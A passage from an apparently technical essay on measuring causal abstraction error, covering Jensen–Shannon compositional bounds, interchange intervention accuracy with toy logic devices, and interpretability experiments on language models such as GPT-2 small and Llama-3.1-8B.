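Rischel and Weichwald's example is a room with two air conditioners, whose settings A₁ and A₂ each range from 1 to 100. The settings are independent, and are uniformly distributed when nobody intervenes. The temperature T also ranges from 1 to 100. If both air conditioners are at 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². If only A₁ is at 100, the probability is proportional to 1/n³. If A₁ is at any other setting, the probability is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, so T is almost certain to be 1.

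The model M′ omits the influence of A₂ on the temperature and is otherwise as close to M as possible. M″ omits the influence of A₁ as well. The table compares their predictions for T when someone sets both air conditioners to 100.

| Comparison | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| M and M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ and M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| M and M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 |

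The KL divergence for each step is small, but the total is about two and a half times the sum of the two. Under this intervention, the probability of a temperature above 1 is 39% in M, about 17% in M′, and about 1.2% in M″. (The paper prints 0.01% for M″, which doesn't follow from its definitions.) The divergence between M′ and M″ weights the outcomes that M″ makes too unlikely by their probabilities under M′, where high temperatures are still fairly rare, while the divergence between M and M″ weights them by their probabilities under M, where they are common.

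The discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. Take three distributions over the positive whole numbers x, with probabilities proportional to 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2ˣ. The divergence from each distribution to the next is finite. But from the first directly to the third, the logarithm of the probability ratio grows in proportion to x, so the sum contains terms proportional to x · 1/x² = 1/x, which add up to infinity. By mixing the distributions, Rischel and Weichwald make both steps arbitrarily small while the direct divergence remains infinite. Cutting the distributions off at a large number then gives finite examples, with two tiny steps and an arbitrarily large direct divergence.

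This would be a serious problem for anyone who develops models gradually. A team might spend years testing M′ against M and still be unable to reliably infer from a small divergence between M′ and M″ how well M″ approximates M.

### A distance that keeps the total within the sum

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem. It compares both distributions with their average m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

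The distance is the square root of this quantity. Without the square root, the triangle inequality can fail. For every outcome, m's probability is at least half of p's and at least half of q's, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, and with base-2 logarithms the distance lies between 0 and 1. The figures in the table use natural logarithms. In base 2 they are about 0.24 and 0.26 for the steps and 0.45 for the whole.

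We can also interpret JSD in terms of guessing. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws a sample from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails, and shows us only the sample. JSD is the average number of bits of information that the sample gives us about the coin toss. It is zero if p and q are the same and one if they have no outcomes in common.

To turn this into an error for causal models, Rischel and Weichwald use category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are causal models with finitely many variables and values, and the arrows are transformations from one model to another. Two arrows can be joined into one if the first ends where the second begins. The grouping doesn't matter when several arrows are joined, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing.

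A transformation assigns every low-level variable to a high-level variable and has two maps. The measurement function works like a constructive τ. The intervention kernel from the previous section maps each high-level intervention to a distribution over low-level ones. Combining two transformations means applying their measurement functions in sequence from the lowest level to the highest, and sampling from their kernels in sequence from the highest level to the lowest.

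The error compares two routes from an intervention on some of the high-level variables to a distribution over high-level states. The direct route applies the intervention to the high-level model. The indirect route draws a corresponding low-level intervention from the kernel, runs the low-level model, and translates the result with the measurement function. The two routes form a square, which "commutes" if they always give the same distribution. The error of the transformation is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, over all sets of high-level variables and all values they can be given.

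The proof that the combined error is at most the sum of the separate errors uses the triangle inequality and the fact that processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. Processing a sample after drawing it adds no information about which distribution it came from. Using a kernel to pick an intervention at random beforehand doesn't help either, since two models are then no easier to tell apart than under the intervention that separates them most.

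Take any intervention on M″, and compare three predictions for its effect:

1. The prediction of M″ itself.
2. The prediction of M′, with the intervention translated down and the result translated up.
3. The prediction of M, with the intervention translated down twice and the result translated up twice.

By definition, predictions 1 and 2 differ by at most the error of the step from M′ to M″. Predictions 2 and 3 both begin by translating the intervention from M″ down to M′, and both end by translating a state of M′ up to M″. Between these steps, prediction 2 uses M′ directly and prediction 3 goes through M, and the results differ by at most the error of the step from M to M′. The shared first and last steps can't increase that difference. By the triangle inequality, predictions 1 and 3 therefore differ by at most the sum of the two errors. This is true of every intervention on M″, including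 the worst one.

### A chain of three models

A variant of the noisy device shows how close the bound can be. Suppose the output gate flips the output with probability 0.02, and the instrument that reads the output flips it again, independently, with the same probability. The reading is wrong if exactly one of the two flips occurs, which has probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392. One simplification ignores the faulty instrument and leaves a flip rate of 0.02. A second also ignores the faulty gate and leaves "A and B and C" without noise.

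The Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.049 for the step from a flip rate of 0.0392 to 0.02, and about 0.100 for the step from 0.02 to 0. The theorem guarantees a total of at most 0.149. The direct distance between flip rates of 0.0392 and 0 is about 0.141.

For a small flip rate p, the distance to the noiseless model is roughly √(p/2), so a distance of 0.1 means the device is wrong in about 2% of runs, not 10%. A flip rate a hundred times smaller still gives a distance of 0.01. The bound becomes less informative as more simplifications are combined. For ten steps with an error of 0.1 each, it guarantees only that the total error is at most 1, which is true of any two models.

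The total error can also be much smaller than the sum of the errors at each step. If one step drops the noise from a model of the noisy device and a later step restores it, each step has an error of 0.100 but the combination has an error of 0. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use a case of this kind to show that a further step can reduce the error. They also prove the additive bound for four related measures, which differ in the routes they compare. A large error at an early stage therefore doesn't prove that the final model is bad, though small errors at every stage guarantee a reasonably good one if their sum stays well below 1.

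### Maps that stretch distances

Rischel and Weichwald's proof works for any distance that has the two properties it uses. Most distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but a distance that depends on a metric on states, such as the 1-Wasserstein distance from the previous section, can violate the other property.

Suppose a variable can be 1 or 2, and the distance between these values is 1. If one model predicts 1 with certainty and another predicts 2 with certainty, the Wasserstein distance between their predictions is 1. Suppose we then map each value to the same value of a second variable, for which the modeller has set the distance between 1 and 2 to 2. The predictions are still 1 and 2, but the Wasserstein distance between them is now 2. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns an error of 1 degree into an error of 1.8 degrees.

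The fix is to allow only "short" maps, which never increase the distance between two points. A kernel maps each point to a distribution, so it is short if the distributions for any two points are no further apart than the points themselves. With this restriction, the Wasserstein error of combined simplifications is also at most the sum of their individual errors.

The factor k for an approximation followed by an abstraction measures the same kind of stretching. If τ is short, k is at most 1 and the error can't grow in the move to the higher-level model. The threshold that turns 0.49 and 0.51 volts into 0 and 1 is not short, so no compositional bound in terms of volts can hold across it unless someone rescales the metrics. Errors can therefore still add up for someone who wants to keep a metric, for example because the size of an error matters, but they have to check every map for stretching.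 The Jensen–Shannon distance makes this check unnecessary because it ignores how far apart the values are.

### Testing a model against the world

All these errors are relative to another model. M itself only approximates the world, and M′ may even be closer to it than M is. Rischel and Weichwald describe a two-player recognition game to connect the error with experiments.

Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B. A then secretly tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, A either carries out the intervention on the real system and measures the variables, or draws their values from the model's prediction. B sees the values and states a probability p that they are real. If they are, B scores 1 + log₂ p, and otherwise 1 + log₂(1 − p).

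B scores 0 by always answering ½, and against a perfect model no strategy does better on average. If real and simulated values never coincide, B can score 1 every time. In general, B's best average score is the JSD between the real and predicted distributions, the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance.

Suppose the real system is the noisy device and the model has no noise. B knows the values are real when an output is wrong, but this happens in only about 1 round in 100, because half the rounds use the model and the device errs in 1 in 50 of the others. A correct output makes it very slightly more likely that the values came from the model. B's best average score is about 0.01, and the distance is the square root of that score, 0.100. An error this small therefore takes many rounds to detect.

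The point of the game is that one need not play it again for every simplified model. Let e(M) be B's best average score against M, under whichever intervention suits B most, and let M′ be a simplification of M. Then

√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + error of the step from M to M′

If M has a score of 0.01 and the step from M to M′ has an error of 0.1, the square root of M′'s score is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. We therefore know, without running a new experiment, that B's average score against M′ is at most 0.04.

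The argument assumes that the two models refer to the same physical operations. Measuring a variable of M′ has to mean measuring the corresponding group in M and applying the measurement function. Intervening on M′ has to have the same effect as drawing an intervention on M from the kernel and carrying it out. Rischel and Weichwald leave terms like "the same effect" informal, and this is probably the weakest part of the guarantee. If the kernel represents a heater as warming the room evenly but the fan is broken, experiments on M no longer limit the error of M′.

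### Checking a model one link at a time

The additive bound covers models stacked on top of each other. A similar rule within a single pair of models would save a lot of work. With such a rule, if X affects Y and Y affects Z, checking the links from X to Y and from Y to Z would be enough to conclude that the model is also right about the effect of X on Z.

Zennaro and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, even if the error on both links is 0. In their counterexample, the low-level model has arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, plus a direct arrow from X to Z. The high-level model has the same three variables and values but lacks the direct arrow.

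For example, let X be a fair coin flip, let Y copy X, and let Z = X AND Y. In the high-level model, Y also copies X, but Z is 0 if Y is 0, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability if Y is 1.

Both models give identical predictions for the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z. In both, setting Y to 0 makes Z equal 0, and setting Y to 1 gives Z = 1 a probability of ½, because X in the low-level model is still a fair coin. But setting X to 1 makes Y and Z both equal 1 in the low-level model, whereas the high-level model still gives Z = 1 a probability of only ½. The Jensen–Shannon distance between these two predictions for Z is about 0.56.

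The check of the link from Y to Z goes wrong because setting Y cuts it off from X. X then varies independently of Y, so its direct influence on Z looks like noise. Setting X instead makes Y move with it, and the apparent noise disappears.

This is consistent with the additive theorem, in which each step's error is calculated over all sets of variables at once. That error includes the effect of setting X, so it was never 0 for these two models. Rischel and Weichwald's measure also compares the joint distribution of all the variables. When someone sets Y to 1, X and Z are always equal in the low-level model and unrelated in the high-level one, so the missing arrow makes the error greater than 0 even then. Zennaro and colleagues measure the error for one set of causes and one set of effects at a time, and an error of 0 for each such pair is a much weaker finding.

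They prove a similar result for interventions on several variables. A model can be right about how each of two variables affects a third but wrong about their joint effect. The regrouped device is an example. Its output probabilities match the model's when someone sets only A or only S, but not when someone sets both to 1.

Zennaro and colleagues point out that you can't evaluate a combined intervention just by evaluating its parts, so the number of separate checks grows very quickly with the number of variables.

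### Abstraction as a relation between queries

Lorenz and Tull (2026) also use category theory in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, but they aim to give the many definitions of abstraction a common language rather than to measure error. They describe what one can ask of a model as a set of queries, such as the distribution of the outputs given the inputs and an intervention that sets the variable Z to some value. An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones. For every pair, translating a low-level input and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating the answer. Category theorists call a family of translations that meets this condition a natural transformation.

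An upward abstraction maps specific low-level interventions to high-level queries, as ω does, while a downward abstraction maps the general form of a high-level query, such as "set S to some value", to a low-level counterpart. Researchers have usually presented causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental and that constructive abstraction and most other established notions are downward abstractions. Their definitions also apply to models outside the usual causal framework, including quantum circuits.

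They also introduce a stricter requirement that is relevant to the problem of checking links. A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable from all its direct causes together. In a mechanism-level abstraction, the two models must match under interventions, and every high-level mechanism must also match a combination of low-level mechanisms. The example with the missing arrow immediately fails this requirement because Z depends on both X and Y in the low-level model but only on Y in the high-level one. The earlier test of the link from Y to Z compared only an average over X.

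For two models with the same variables and the same arrows, errors add up mechanism by mechanism, at least if we measure them by the Jensen–Shannon distance. We can turn one model into the other by replacing one mechanism at a time. The rest of the model stays the same during each replacement, so the predictions shift by no more than the largest distance between the old and new mechanisms over all values of the direct causes. By the triangle inequality, the total shift is at most the sum of these distances. This argument uses the same two facts as Rischel and Weichwald's theorem.

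Lorenz and Tull's condition requires equality for every query. They leave to future work a version in which the two sides only have to be close.

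## What does interchange intervention accuracy tell us?

The measures so far require a complete translation of low-level states into high-level ones, and several also require finding the worst of all the allowed interventions. Both are easy for a device with five wires but much harder for a neural network, which computes with thousands or millions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusted without anyone choosing their roles. Researchers who test simple explanations of such networks usually rely on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the network and the high-level model give the same output after one particular kind of intervention.

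### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention involves two inputs, called the base and the source, and one inner variable. To test whether a device's inner wire plays the role of S, we do the following:

1. Run the model and the device on the source input, and record the value of S in the model and of the inner wire in the device.
2. Run both on the base input, but set S and the inner wire to the recorded values.
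3. Compare the two outputs.

If the base is 0 0 1 and the source is 1 1 0, then S is 1 on the source. Copying this value into the base run gives Y = 1, because C is 1 in the base. A device with the intended wiring also outputs 1. In the regrouped device, the inner wire is low on the source because b and c are not both high, so the device's output stays 0 and the comparison fails.

Each system receives a copy of its own value, so nobody has to specify beforehand which voltage stands for S = 1. For example, a device would pass every comparison even if its inner wire were low exactly when A and B are both 1, as long as its last gate undid the inversion.

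Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA as the share of successful comparisons over all ordered pairs of inputs:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ H(b, S from s) = τ_Y(L(b, m from s)) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, b is the base, s is the source, and 1[…] equals 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. H and L are the outputs of the high-level and low-level models after the interchange, and m is the part of the low-level model that should correspond to S. The map τ_Y translates only the output, for example by picking the answer that a network scores highest. If the base and the source are the same input, the interchange changes nothing, so those pairs measure ordinary accuracy.

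### An average of 0-or-1 errors

Geiger and colleagues place IIA within a general definition of approximate transformation, which leaves three things to the user: a function Sim that compares two high-level states and returns a number, a probability distribution P over low-level interventions, and a statistic that condenses the results into a single score. For each intervention i drawn from P, one calculates

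Sim(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)))

and then takes the statistic, such as the average or the maximum. There is no separate average over contexts because these models are deterministic and an intervention can also set the inputs.

Their example compares a model that adds two whole numbers with a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. The map τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. This happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

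The definition gives the worst-case measure of Beckers and colleagues when the statistic is the maximum. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, the statistic is the average, and P covers only interchange interventions. The quantity 1 − IIA is therefore an average error in which every wrong output counts as 1 and nothing else counts. Unlike the expected error used earlier for the three devices, it also averages over interventions.

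The definition still uses τ, but it doesn't need a complete translation, because Geiger and colleagues build the missing part of τ from the runs. They translate the state that the low-level part reaches on an input into the value that the high-level variable has on the same input. States that no input produces get no translation. They point out that the abstraction fails if two inputs lead to the same low-level state but different high-level values.

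### A network that gets every input right

The paper that proposed IIA, first posted in 2021, illustrates it with a tiny network for the function "p and q". The high-level model has two inner variables, V₁ = p and V₂ = q, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network has two inner units:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network gives the correct output for all four input pairs.

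If we now align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂, six of the 32 interchanges fail (there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable), so the IIA is 81.25%. One failure has p = 0 and q = 1 in the base and p = 1 and q = 0 in the source. Copying V₁ from the source makes both variables 1, so the model outputs 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, and their sum of 0.95 is below the threshold of 1, so the network outputs 0. When both inputs are 1 and there is no intervention, the sum exceeds 1 only because each unit also receives 0.05 from the other input, and the interchange removes those contributions. In four of the six failures the sum is exactly 1, which counts as an output of 0.

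Geiger and colleagues used the example to introduce a training method. They train the network both to give the right ordinary answers and to match the high-level model's output after interchanges. In the example, a single update raises IIA to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

### Rotating the state before copying part of it

A low score can also mean that the researcher picked the wrong part of the network. A network may spread one variable over many units and use each unit for several variables, which a constructive map doesn't allow. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by rotating the network's state before copying any part of it.

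They treat the values of a group of units as a vector h and choose a rotation R. They rotate the base and source vectors, replace some coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and rotate the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h(b) + C·R·h(s))

C keeps the coordinates to be copied and sets the others to zero, while K does the opposite. The network then continues from h_new as usual. The distributed form of IIA is again the share of interchanges after which the outputs match.

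Another small network for "p and q" shows why the rotation matters. Its two units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we copy h₁ from the input 1 1 into a run on 0 1. The causal model predicts 1, but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs 0. If we first rotate the two units back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are p and q. Copying the first coordinate then gives the network the same state it has on 1 1, so it outputs 1. All 32 interchanges succeed with the rotation, compared with 30 without it.

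In larger networks, nobody can find the rotation by inspection, so distributed alignment search looks for it automatically. It leaves the network and the high-level model unchanged and adjusts R step by step to make as many interchanges as possible succeed. In one test, the network had been trained to say whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For a high-level model that first checks each pair for equality, the search reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A systematic search over unrotated groups of units reached at most 60%. A rival model, in which the inner variable stores the identity of the first object, got about 50%, the score expected from guessing when two answers are equally common.

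The rotation is fitted to increase IIA, and the search also raised IIA in random networks with a very large inner layer, though it could not do so in small random networks.

### The three devices over all 64 pairs

The devices have eight possible inputs, which give 64 ordered pairs of base and source. For each pair, we copy the value of the inner wire in the device, and of S in the model, from the source run into the base run. For the regrouped device, this aligns the B-and-C wire with S. If the base input is A, B, C and the source input is A′, B′, C′, then after the interchange the model outputs "A′ and B′ and C", while the regrouped device outputs "A and B′ and C′".

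| Device | IIA, all 64 pairs | Pairs where the model gives 1 (8) | Pairs where the model gives 0 (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Always-zero | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Regrouped | 81.25% | 25% | 89.3% |

The noisy device matches the model in 98% of runs for every pair. The model outputs 1 only when A′, B′ and C are all 1, which happens for 8 pairs, and the always-zero device is wrong only for those pairs. The regrouped device also outputs 1 for 8 pairs, but only two of them are among the model's 8. Its output therefore differs from the model's for the other six pairs in each set, so 12 of the 64 comparisons fail.

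A device that never outputs 1 thus scores higher on IIA than one that computes the right function on every input. This happens because the model outputs 0 for seven of the eight pairs, and IIA counts a matching 0 as correct however it was produced. The regrouped device responds to its inner wire and sometimes outputs 1 when the model outputs 0, an error that a device stuck at 0 cannot make.

Comparing the scores with a base rate shows this. Always answering 0 matches the model in 87.5% of cases. The always-zero device only equals that rate and the regrouped device falls below it, so neither score is evidence that the inner wire plays the role of S. If we rescale the scores so that always answering 0 gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1, the noisy device scores (0.98 − 0.875)/0.125 = 0.84, the always-zero device 0, and the regrouped device −0.5. Rescaling keeps the devices in the same order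 but makes it clear that 87.5% is not a good result.

One can also test only pairs for which the intervention should change the output, as *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) does for language models. In the small model, copying S changes the output for 12 of the 64 pairs, half of them from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. The always-zero and regrouped devices both match the model's final output for six of the 12. If we also require the device's output to change, the always-zero device matches on none and the regrouped device still matches on six. This is the only one of these counts that puts the regrouped device ahead, and it seems closer to what an engineer would want to know about an inner wire.

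The regrouped device's low score applies only to this hypothesis. If the high-level model has an inner variable "B and C" instead of S, the device scores 100%. The always-zero device stays at 87.5%, since the new model's output is also 0 for seven out of eight pairs.

### When a hypothesis fits only some inputs

Real networks often score in the middle. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis with 70% successful interchanges is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They propose using different high-level models for different inputs.

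One experiment used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The hypotheses tested for each layer were that it still holds the three numbers separately, that it already holds the sum of two of them, or that it holds the complete sum. The separate-numbers hypothesis fitted well up to layer 4, and only the complete-sum hypothesis fitted well by layer 11. In between, all the partial hypotheses had intermediate scores, so the network moves from one stage to the next gradually.

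The model whose inner variable is the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial. Its inner variable is already the answer, so copying the variable copies the answer, and we learn nothing about how the network computed it. The regrouped device would pass the same test if we treated its output wire as the "inner" variable.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a hypothesis's strength alongside its IIA. Strength is the share of inputs that the hypothesis assigns to a non-trivial model. Assigning all inputs to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy and a strength of 0, while assigning them all to one non-trivial model gives full strength but usually lower accuracy. To balance the two, they build a graph for each model with the inputs as points. The link between two inputs has weight 1 if the interchanges succeed in both directions, ½ if only one succeeds, and 0 if neither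 does. A procedure then assigns to one model the largest group of inputs it can find whose average link weight stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns further inputs to other models in the same way, and the rest to the trivial model.

The clearest results come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100% in layer 10, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs. One combination of models covered 75%, and another covered 88%, although each model in it covered less than half on its own. When they required an IIA of only 80%, every model they compared covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not distinguish between rival hypotheses on this task.

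Base rates cause trouble here too. The procedure scores each group only on pairs from within it, so a group can be free of errors because no pair in it tests the hypothesis. The largest group of inputs on which the regrouped device passes every interchange for S contains five of the eight: 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 0, 1 0 0 and 1 0 1. By this standard, a wrong hypothesis explains 62.5% of the inputs perfectly. But S is 0 on all five, so no interchange among them produces a 1. The always-zero device has an even larger error-free group, with six inputs.

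Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use similar graphs to find where a hypothesis fails. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, read lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs passed in both directions. The well-explained group contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle of the list fell into the other group. The researchers then trained a classifier on the network's inner features to sort inputs it had not seen. IIA was 98% within the group it picked out. Because these inputs played no part in forming the groups, this is better evidence than a perfect score on inputs selected for passing.

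In their other large experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. They conclude that the part they isolated separates a few large language clusters and does not represent language in general. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so even a part of the network with no effect could score well within such a group.

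### What a perfect score leaves open

According to Geiger and colleagues, the two models stand in the causal abstraction relation if IIA is 100% over all pairs of inputs. They apply this to a high-level model reduced to its inputs, its output and one inner variable, and they define the relation by whether the outputs agree. The exact condition given at the beginning is stricter because the whole translated state has to match.

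IIA can be 100% even when the device doesn't compute the model's intermediate variable. Suppose we replace S with a variable N that counts how many of A and B are 1, and let Y be 1 if N = 2 and C = 1. Compare this model with a faultless device whose inner wire carries "a and b". After every interchange, both output 1 exactly if A′, B′ and C are all 1, so IIA is 100%. But the wire is low both when N = 0 and when N = 1, so no map can recover N from the wire. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention. Models with different variables and mechanisms therefore get the same score as long as those outputs agree.

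Méloux and colleagues add that other inner variables may still violate the exact condition. Suppose the model passes S through a second variable S′ before the last gate. In the device, the wire for S′ leads nowhere, and m connects directly to the output gate. Copying S succeeds for all 64 pairs, but copying S′ fails for 12. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks with this kind of bypass. They behave correctly, but flipping an inner bit that should change the output has no effect. Interchanges reveal the fault if someone tests the bypassed variable.

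IIA doesn't cover states that no input produces. Lorenz and Tull define "interchange abstraction", which is weaker than constructive abstraction because it requires agreement only for values that arise in the low-level model. If a device's inner wire is always at 0 or 5 volts, its IIA doesn't measure what happens at 2 volts. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to explain normal operation, but it does to an engineer who worries about a failing power supply.

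A network may also contain more than the high-level variable suggests. In a second experiment on distributed alignment search, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. IIA was 100% for a high-level model with an inner variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split the corresponding part of the network into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the network was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. The high-level model still predicts the outputs correctly, so this is not an error in the abstraction, but it would be misleading to say that the network represents entailment.

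The choice of pairs can also change the score. The always-zero device's IIA is 1 minus the share of pairs for which the model gives 1, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 100% depending on which pairs are selected. Even leaving out pairs in which the base and the source are the same input, as the graphs of Pîslar and colleagues do, makes a difference. Without these eight pairs, the regrouped device falls from 81.25% to 78.6%, while the always-zero device stays at 87.5%. In large networks, nobody can test all pairs. A toy version of the task with two pairs of objects and only three shapes already has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs, and copying two variables from two different sources takes 531,441 interchanges.

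### Why researchers use it anyway

As Méloux and colleagues note, IIA requires only a guess about which part of the system corresponds to which variable and a way to copy that part's state from one run to another. It does not require a full translation of values that also works backwards, from a high-level value to the low-level states that realise it. Such a translation is usually unavailable for the inner state of a language model, so a measure that depended on it could not be calculated. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits distributed alignment search with making interchange interventions practical for large language models, beyond small controlled settings.

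*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with several billion parameters, and found that IIA can reveal something that ordinary accuracy misses. IIA depends heavily on how well the network does the task, and the best score, 0.86, rose when the researchers kept only inputs that Alpaca answers correctly. They also tested 1,000 inputs that it gets wrong, where its ordinary accuracy is 0. IIA fell as expected but stayed far above 0, and largely the same layers and positions had high scores. The researchers interpret this as evidence that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. If a task has only two possible answers, any intervention that scrambles the output will turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the stable pattern across layers is stronger evidence for their interpretation than the score itself.

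## Over which interventions, inputs and variables should the error be counted?

IIA weights every pair of inputs equally, which gives the always-zero device a score of 87.5%. Different weights can reverse the ranking of two devices. Suppose each of the three input bits is independently 1 with probability 0.1, so the input 1 1 1 has probability 0.001. Suppose also that we make no interventions and count only wrong outputs. The regrouped device then makes no errors, so the table compares the other two.

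| How we count wrong outputs | Noisy device | Always-zero device |
|---|---|---|
| Average over inputs and noise | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Worst input, average over noise | 0.02 | 1 |
| Worst input and worst noise | 1 | 1 |

On average, the always-zero device is wrong one-twentieth as often as the noisy device. But on its worst input it is always wrong, while the noisy device is wrong 2% of the time on every input. If we also take the worst case over the noise, the two devices have the same error.

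Suppose the output is an alarm that should sound when three sensors trigger together. The always-zero device is right 99.9% of the time, but it never sounds the alarm.

The choice of allowed interventions affects the error in the same way. Beckers and colleagues define expected error by the worst allowed intervention, so if setting the inputs is allowed, the always-zero device again has an error of 1, however rare the input 1 1 1 is in normal use.

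### Worst cases, averages and thresholds

A worst-case score holds for every user, whether their inputs are mostly 1s or mostly 0s, so nobody has to know how probable each input is. But somebody has to find the worst case, which is easy with eight inputs and usually impossible with a large network. The worst case may also be irrelevant, like a room with one superheated corner.

Averages are easy to estimate by sampling, and they reflect what a user will normally experience if the sample resembles normal use. But a sample can miss a rare fault. With inputs drawn as above, it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the always-zero device fail at least once, compared with 149 for the noisy device. Testing each of the eight inputs once is certain to reveal the always-zero device's fault.

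Threshold rules suit people who need a yes or a no, and they can ignore errors too small to matter, but they still require a choice between averages and worst cases. A rule that at least 99% of runs must be right accepts the always-zero device and rejects the noisy one, while a rule that no input may fail more than 5% of the time does the opposite. Any threshold also separates cases that hardly differ, such as error rates of 4.9% and 5.1%.

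### Allowing for a change in the environment

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* takes a middle course between one distribution and all possible ones. The method estimates the environment, meaning the distribution of the outside influences, from data and considers every environment within a distance ε of it. The error of an abstraction map τ is then

max over environments ρ within ε of [ Σ_i q(i) · D(τ; ρ, i) ]

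Here D is the mismatch between the two routes in environment ρ under intervention i, and q(i) is the weight of that intervention. The error is thus a worst case over environments and an average over interventions. The learning method looks for the τ that makes it smallest. (The average over environments mentioned earlier is how the researchers score finished maps in their tests.)

The distance between environments is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Unlike the 1-Wasserstein distance described earlier, it averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

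We can apply a simplified version to the devices, in which the inputs shift in the same way for the device and the model. The squared distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ. The smallest shift that makes 1 1 1 more probable changes inputs that already have two 1s, so for small ε the probability of 1 1 1 can rise from 0.001 to 0.001 + ε². The always-zero device therefore has a lower error than the noisy one up to ε ≈ 0.14 and a higher error beyond that. If the noise may shift as well, the noisy device's error also rises by ε², and the always-zero device still has the lower error. The ranking depends on how large a shift we allow and on what may shift.

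The paper's guarantees cover linear abstraction maps and models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. One theorem shows that, if extreme noise values are rare enough, one can choose a radius ε that includes the true environment with any desired probability below 1. This radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. With six low-level variables, halving it takes about 64 times as many samples.

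The main robustness result bounds the error of a learned map T:

worst-case error ≤ Σ_i q(i) · (‖Z_i‖ + r_H + r_L · ‖T‖)²

‖Z_i‖ is the size of the mismatch on the training data under intervention i. The allowances r_H and r_L limit how far the high-level and low-level data may shift, and they grow with ε. ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map stretches a difference between two low-level states. A map that fits the data well can therefore have a poor guarantee if it magnifies small shifts. The bound does not cover environments beyond the chosen radius.

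The researchers added noise to the data and compared their robust method with others, including a non-robust version that differed only in having ε set to 0. One task was to translate coloured images of handwritten digits into 64 numbers that describe them. With noise in all the test data, the average error was 215 for the robust method and about 22,200 for the non-robust version. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 320, with standard deviations of about 150 or more, so this is much weaker evidence that robustness helps. In simulations with linear equations, the non-robust version was slightly better when the test data contained little noise.

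### From training loss to abstraction error

Another kind of guarantee starts from how well a model fits its training data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* learns the high-level model without needing an expert to propose one. It assumes that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the high-level variables. During training, the algorithm adjusts the factors and equations to make the data observed with and without interventions as probable as possible.

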